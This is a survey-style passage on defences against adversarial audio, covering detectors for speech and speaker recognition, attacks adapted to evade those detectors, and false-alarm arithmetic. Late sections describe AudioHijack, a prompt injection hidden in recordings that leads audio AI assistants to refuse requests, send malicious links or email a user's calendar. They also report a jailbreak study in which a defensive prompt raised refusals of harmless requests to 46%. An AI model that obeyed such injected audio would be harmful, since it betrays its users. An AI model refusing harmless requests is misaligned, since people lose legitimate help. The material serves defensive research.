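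### How WaveGuard compares two transcripts

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built a detector that works with any speech recogniser:

1. The recogniser transcribes the received audio.
2. The software makes an altered copy of the audio.
3. The recogniser transcribes the copy.
4. The software counts how many single-character edits turn one transcript into the other and divides this by the length of the longer one. The result is the character error rate.
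5. If the rate exceeds a threshold, the software flags the audio.

In one test, the recogniser transcribed a perturbed clip as "browse to evil dot com". It transcribed an altered copy of that clip as "i'm sure i don't know what you'e talking about", almost exactly what the speaker had said. None of the five alterations the researchers tried changed the transcript of the clean clip.

Three of these alterations are simple. The first reduces the sampling rate from 16,000 to 6,000 samples per second and then fills in the missing samples. The second rounds each sample to 6 bits, which leaves 64 possible values. The third turns down the lowest and highest frequencies.

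The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of it. The first converts the audio to a mel spectrogram with 80 frequency bands, which discards phase (where each wave is in its cycle), and then estimates a waveform that fits the spectrogram. The second, linear predictive coding, keeps 20 numbers for each 25 milliseconds to describe how the throat and mouth shaped the sound, and replaces the buzz of the vocal folds with random noise.

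Hussain and colleagues tested the detector on 100 recordings and four kinds of attack. Against the three attacks that produced a chosen phrase, it classified 95% to 100% of clips correctly, depending on the alteration. Against the fourth, a universal perturbation that only garbled the words, accuracy was 83% to 92%. A garbled transcript is often still fairly close to the original, so the two transcripts differ less.

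The same problem arises if the attacker's phrase resembles what the speaker said. Suppose a perturbation turns "lock the door" into "unlock the door", and the alteration restores the true words. The transcripts then differ by two characters out of 15, a character error rate of 13%. A threshold low enough to catch this would also flag ordinary clips in which the recogniser misspelled a word or two. The phrases in the tests, such as "hey google cancel my medical appointment", were unrelated to the recordings, so the reported accuracy doesn't cover this case.

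### Comparing several speech recognisers

Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program independently, because a flaw in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to speech recognition in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*. Their detector, MVP-EARS, gives the same audio to the recogniser it protects and to one or more others. It converts each transcript to a code for its pronunciation and measures how similar the codes are, so different spellings of the same sound don't count as a disagreement. A classifier then decides whether the recognisers disagree too much.

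In a typical example, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't", and the attacker's phrase is "a sight for sore eyes". DeepSpeech 0.1.0, the target of the attack, outputs the attacker's phrase. Google's and Amazon's services output the speaker's words, and even the next version of DeepSpeech outputs "I wish you live".

With three additional recognisers, MVP-EARS classified 99.88% of clips correctly. It wrongly flagged about 1 of 2,400 clean clips and missed about 5 of 2,400 perturbed ones. However, the clean clips were clear audiobook readings, and recognisers disagree more often about speech in a noisy kitchen. When Zeng and colleagues used a recogniser that made more mistakes on ordinary speech, accuracy fell below 80%.

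The method depends on perturbations failing to transfer from one recogniser to another, which was a reasonable assumption in 2018. Zeng and colleagues tried to fool two recognisers with one clip by applying an attack on each in turn, but the clip fooled only one. Attacks made for Kaldi, an open recogniser, stopped working when the researchers changed just one of its settings.

Later attacks have weakened the assumption. Hussain and colleagues describe one called Devil's Whisper, which used a substitute model to hide commands in music. When the music was played through loudspeakers, 98% of the target commands succeeded against commercial assistants from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A single clip did not necessarily fool all the assistants, but the result shows that attackers can fool recognisers whose parameters they have never seen.

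Zeng and colleagues anticipated this and also trained the classifier on artificial sets of similarity scores, which represented clips that fool several recognisers but not all of them. This can help only if at least one recogniser still transcribes the audio correctly.

### Unstable scores and uncertain outputs

A speaker recognition system gives a score for how closely a voice matches an enrolled user's, so there is no transcript to compare. *FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this score changes when the audio is altered. It makes eight copies of a recording: two with added noise, two with coarser rounding, and one each with compression, echo, short gaps and missing frequency bands. It subtracts the original's score from each copy's and calculates statistics such as the variance and range of the differences. A classifier then looks for unusual patterns in these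 statistics. It learns only from ordinary recordings, so it isn't tied to one method of attack.

The paper's headline figure of 98.7% of attacks stopped includes attacks that failed to fool the speaker recogniser as well as those the detector flagged. The detector itself flagged 86% to 94% of perturbed clips, depending on the task, and wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of ordinary ones.

Wang and colleagues also played perturbed clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The protected system resisted at least 96% of these attacks on every phone. But with background noise at 60 dB, the speaker recogniser already resisted at least 95% of them without any detector.

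*DistriBlock* doesn't need altered copies. At each step, a speech recogniser assigns a probability to every letter or word fragment it could output. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023), in *DistriBlock*, expected these probabilities to be more evenly spread when the audio contains a perturbation. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*. For a choice between two letters, the entropy is 0.08 bits if their probabilities are 99% and 1%, and 1 bit if both are 50%.

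A simpler measure worked slightly better. It is the median of all the probabilities at each step, averaged over the clip. When the recogniser is confident, one option gets nearly all the probability, so the median is close to zero.

Pizarro and colleagues tested this on seven recognisers covering four languages. They report an average AUC of 99%, or 97% when the clean clips were noisy. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random perturbed clip a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

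With thresholds set for about 1% false positives, the detector classified 91.6% of clips correctly. Half the clips were clean, so it must have caught only about 84% of the perturbed ones, even though its AUC was 99%. Attacks that merely garbled the words were much harder to detect. Catching at least half of them required thresholds so low that the detector also flagged 49% of clean clips on average.

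### Removing sound that people cannot hear

A defender can also give the altered copy to the speech model in place of the original, rather than using it only as a check. In Hussain and colleagues' tests, this often restored the speaker's words if the attacker had hidden the perturbation below the masking threshold, but it was much less successful if the attacker had trained the perturbation to survive room echoes. This filtering removes part of the speech along with part of the attack, unlike subtracting a perturbation whose waveform is known.

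Dompteur, which Eisenhofer and colleagues presented in 2021, deletes everything below the masking threshold and passes the rest to the recogniser. A listener should barely notice the loss, but it removes any perturbation hidden below the threshold. An attacker who knows about the filter has to put the perturbation above the threshold, where people can hear it.

Pizarro and colleagues point out that an audible perturbation can still mislead the recogniser. Dompteur therefore depends on somebody hearing the sound and realising that it is an attack. People may instead take it for ordinary background noise, as many of Liu and colleagues' listeners did, and on an automated telephone line nobody is listening. The filter is more useful when an attacker needs the perturbation to be inaudible, for example to send a command to a phone in a quiet bedroom.

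### Attackers who know the test

An adaptive attacker can include the defender's alteration in the search for a perturbation. For WaveGuard, Hussain and colleagues carried out the search as

minimise ℓ(*s* + *d*, *t*) + ℓ(*g*(*s* + *d*), *t*), subject to a limit on the peak of *d*

where *g* is the alteration. The first term makes the recogniser transcribe the received audio as the attacker's phrase *t*, and the second does the same for the altered copy. If both succeed, the two transcripts match and the detector has nothing to flag. Some alterations, such as rounding, don't show the optimiser which way to adjust each sample, so the attack uses an approximation for that step.

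The table gives the average loudness of perturbations that brought the detector down to guessing or worse:

| Alteration used by the detector | Perturbation relative to the speech |
|---|---|
| No detector | −45 dB |
| Turning down low and high frequencies | −44 dB |
| Rounding to 6 bits | −37 dB |
| Reducing the sampling rate | −33 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | −17 dB |
| Rebuilding from a mel spectrogram | −15 dB |

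The simple alterations offer little protection. The last two make the attack considerably harder because the perturbation has to change features of the sound that the compact description keeps. Hussain and colleagues conclude that only clearly audible perturbations can defeat them.

This is an improvement for files that people listen to closely, but it matters less in a room, where Li and colleagues' perturbations were already about this loud or louder. The figures also come from only one attack method, so they show that louder perturbations are sufficient but don't rule out quieter ones.

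An earlier detector shows the risk of trusting a defense because an attack on it failed. It transcribed the first part of a clip separately and checked whether the result matched the start of the full transcript. Its designers tested it against attackers who partly knew the method. According to Hussain and colleagues, other researchers then accounted for different cutting points when searching for adversarial audio and fooled the detector every time.

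*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, a 2022 study of 22 transformations, examined similar defences for systems that identify voices. Wang and colleagues cite it among methods that filter the audio first, and argue that adaptive attackers can easily bypass such methods. Their own comparison of 15 alterations gives a more mixed picture. They measured how much further the similarity score fell for a perturbed clip than for a clean one, on a scale from −1 to 1, with the same limit on the perturbation's strength each time:

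| Alteration | Attacker unaware of it | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Compression | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Coarser rounding | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Added echo | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 |
| Rebuilding from a mel spectrogram | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Filtering | 0.18 | −0.16 |

A negative value means that the perturbed clip was more stable than the clean one, so the usual test would favour the attack. Seven of the 15 alterations gave negative values. Adding noise remained effective, probably because the attacker can't predict the exact noise and has to find a perturbation that works on average. Rebuilding the audio from a mel spectrogram also remained effective, as it had in WaveGuard, but Wang and colleagues left it out of their detector because it multiplied the running time by almost 300.

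They then attacked the full detector by searching for perturbations that survived all six types of alteration it uses. The success rate reached about 75% once the perturbation was loud enough to bring the signal-to-noise ratio below 15 dB. To find out whether people would notice, they played 60 perturbed clips to each of 31 volunteers. Louder perturbations fooled the detector more often but the volunteers less often. At the level where the detector and the volunteers were equally accurate, both were right 84% of the time.

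Wang and colleagues treat this 84% as the system's worst case, because at any other level either the detector or a listener would do better. But the volunteers had agreed to judge whether each clip was an attack. A bank that checks voices automatically has no listener, and people who aren't expecting attacks would probably notice fewer of them.

DistriBlock was easier to defeat. Pizarro and colleagues added a penalty for unusual output probabilities to the attack, and the accuracy of the median test fell to 45%, slightly worse than guessing. The new perturbations were louder, at −5 to −18 dB instead of −31 to −54 dB, so the researchers built a second test that filtered out noise, transcribed the audio again, and flagged clips whose transcript changed. It classified 92% of clips correctly.

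The attack was designed to fool only the first test, so the result doesn't show whether the two tests together would stop an attacker who expected both. Such an attacker could add the noise filter to the search, just as Hussain and colleagues added *g*. Pizarro and colleagues did not test this attack, which might require an even louder perturbation.

### AudioHijack and current audio language models

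Most of these detectors date from when speech models only transcribed words or identified voices. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (April 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested similar defences against their attack, AudioHijack, on models that answer questions and use tools.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a meeting recording or identify a song. An attacker has altered the recording beforehand, without knowing what the user will ask. The attacker wants the assistant to do something else, such as refuse the request, give the user a malicious link, or read the user's calendar and email its contents.

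AudioHijack requires the attacker to have the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. It divides the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and passes each through a short filter that resembles the echo of a room. It adjusts these filters until the model gives the response the attacker wants to many different user instructions. It also increases the model's attention to the altered audio, which is how strongly that audio influences each word of the answer.

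Chen and colleagues trained each attack on 100 instructions and tested it on 100 others. Across 13 models, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. They report signal-to-noise ratios of at least 28.6 dB, but they measured these against a version of the recording with natural echo, not against the original, so the ratios leave out the change caused by adding the echo.

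They also tested commercial voice agents with clips that had worked on open models. Success rates ranged from 52% to 98% for two agents from Microsoft and Mistral, and from 14% to 65% for a larger Mistral agent, which shares its audio encoder with the open model but has a different language model. These rates only cover clips that had already succeeded once, but they are still a problem for the MVP-EARS approach, because a second model with the same encoder may misinterpret the audio in the same way.

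The researchers then tried several defences:

| Defence | Result against AudioHijack |
|---|---|
| Warning the model in its prompt, with examples of attacks | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour |
| Having the model check its answer against the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks, with 4% false positives |
| Hiding part of the audio and comparing output probabilities | AUC of 71% to 85% |
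| Altering the audio as in WaveGuard and comparing output probabilities | AUC below 60% |
| Measuring the model's attention | Caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of alarms were real |

The WaveGuard result is striking because the method originally classified nearly every targeted attack correctly, but the two tests differ in important ways. Chen and colleagues compared output probabilities instead of transcripts, because an audio language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. They tried rounding, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding, but not rebuilding the audio from a mel spectrogram, which had been WaveGuard's strongest option. The result is good evidence that the method doesn't carry over unchanged to these models, but a better adaptation might work better.

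Chen and colleagues suggest that the alterations fail to remove the filtered perturbation. This is plausible because an echo of the speech lies at the same frequencies as the speech, so an alteration that keeps the words is likely to keep much of the echo.

The attention test worked best because it measures a change that the attack deliberately causes. It compares how much the answer depends on the recording with how much it depends on the user's instruction, which requires access to the model's internals. When the attacker increased the model's attention less strongly, the test caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

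### False alarms when attacks are rare

All of these tests used about as many attacks as clean clips, or far more attacks than a real system would receive. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%, and that one clip in 10,000 is an attack. In a million clips:

- There are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- There are 999,900 clean clips, and it wrongly flags 9,999 of them.

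Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, about 1 in 100. Catching the one missed attack would hardly change this, because nearly all the alarms come from clean clips. To make half the alarms real, the defender would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01%.

The same calculation with the published figures gives very different results:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False positives | Alarms that would be real |
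|---|---|---|---|
| MVP-EARS, three extra recognisers | 99.8% | 0.04% | 1 in 5 |
| DistriBlock, median test | 84% | 1% | 1 in 120 |
| FraudWhistler, checking a claimed identity | 88% | 5.7% | 1 in 650 |
| Model checking its own answer | 28% | 4% | 1 in 1,400 |

MVP-EARS looks far better than the others, but its false positive rate is based on a single false alarm among 2,400 audiobook clips. Small tests can't establish rates this low. Hussain and colleagues report that WaveGuard detected nearly all targeted attacks of two kinds without any false alarms, but they tested only 100 clean recordings. With no errors in 100 clips, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean clips with no false alarms.

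The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. If a household gives its assistant 20 commands a day, a 1% false positive rate causes about one false alarm every five days. If the assistant responded by asking "Did you say unlock the door?", the question would be a minor nuisance, and worthwhile for commands that open doors or move money. A company that processes millions of clips, however, would find it impractical to send every alarm to a human investigator.

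Defenses that refuse harmful requests can also refuse harmless ones. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) tested defenses on ten open models, using spoken requests for harmful content instead of computed perturbations. A defensive prompt reduced the attacks' average success rate from 24.5% to 6.4%, but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 17.1% to 46.1%. A separate filter had a smaller effect on both, with 16.5% of attacks succeeding and 30.7% of harmless requests refused.

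### Perturbations made for rooms or for people

A perturbation that works over the air has already survived changes made by the loudspeaker, room and microphone. Attackers prepare for these changes by training on alterations much like the ones detectors use. Sadasivan and colleagues blanked out random frequency bands and added noise during their search, and FraudWhistler does both to its test copies. Training a perturbation to work across a room may therefore also help it pass a fragility test.

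The available evidence shows a weaker effect than this argument suggests. One of the attacks in the WaveGuard tests had been trained on simulated room echoes, and the detector still classified 95% to 100% of those clips correctly. An attack that survives an echo can still fail when the audio is rebuilt from a mel spectrogram. But some of the false phrases were sturdier. Rounding to 6 bits changed "hey google cancel my medical appointment" to "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". This left most of the false command intact, with a character error rate of only 14%, close to that of the "unlock the door" example.

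Echoes and background noise in the room also lower the recogniser's confidence when it transcribes clean speech, so those transcripts change more easily. A defender then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, while the perturbations are becoming more stable.

The test may not detect perturbations aimed at people. If a sound misleads a listener but not the speech model, the model's transcript is correct before and after the alteration, so there may be no change to measure. The defender could ask human listeners what they hear in the altered copies, but that would be far too slow for a live call. Such a perturbation, if one exists, might also survive the alteration. People listen through different loudspeakers, in different rooms and with different hearing, so a sound that reliably misled them would have to withstand all of those changes.
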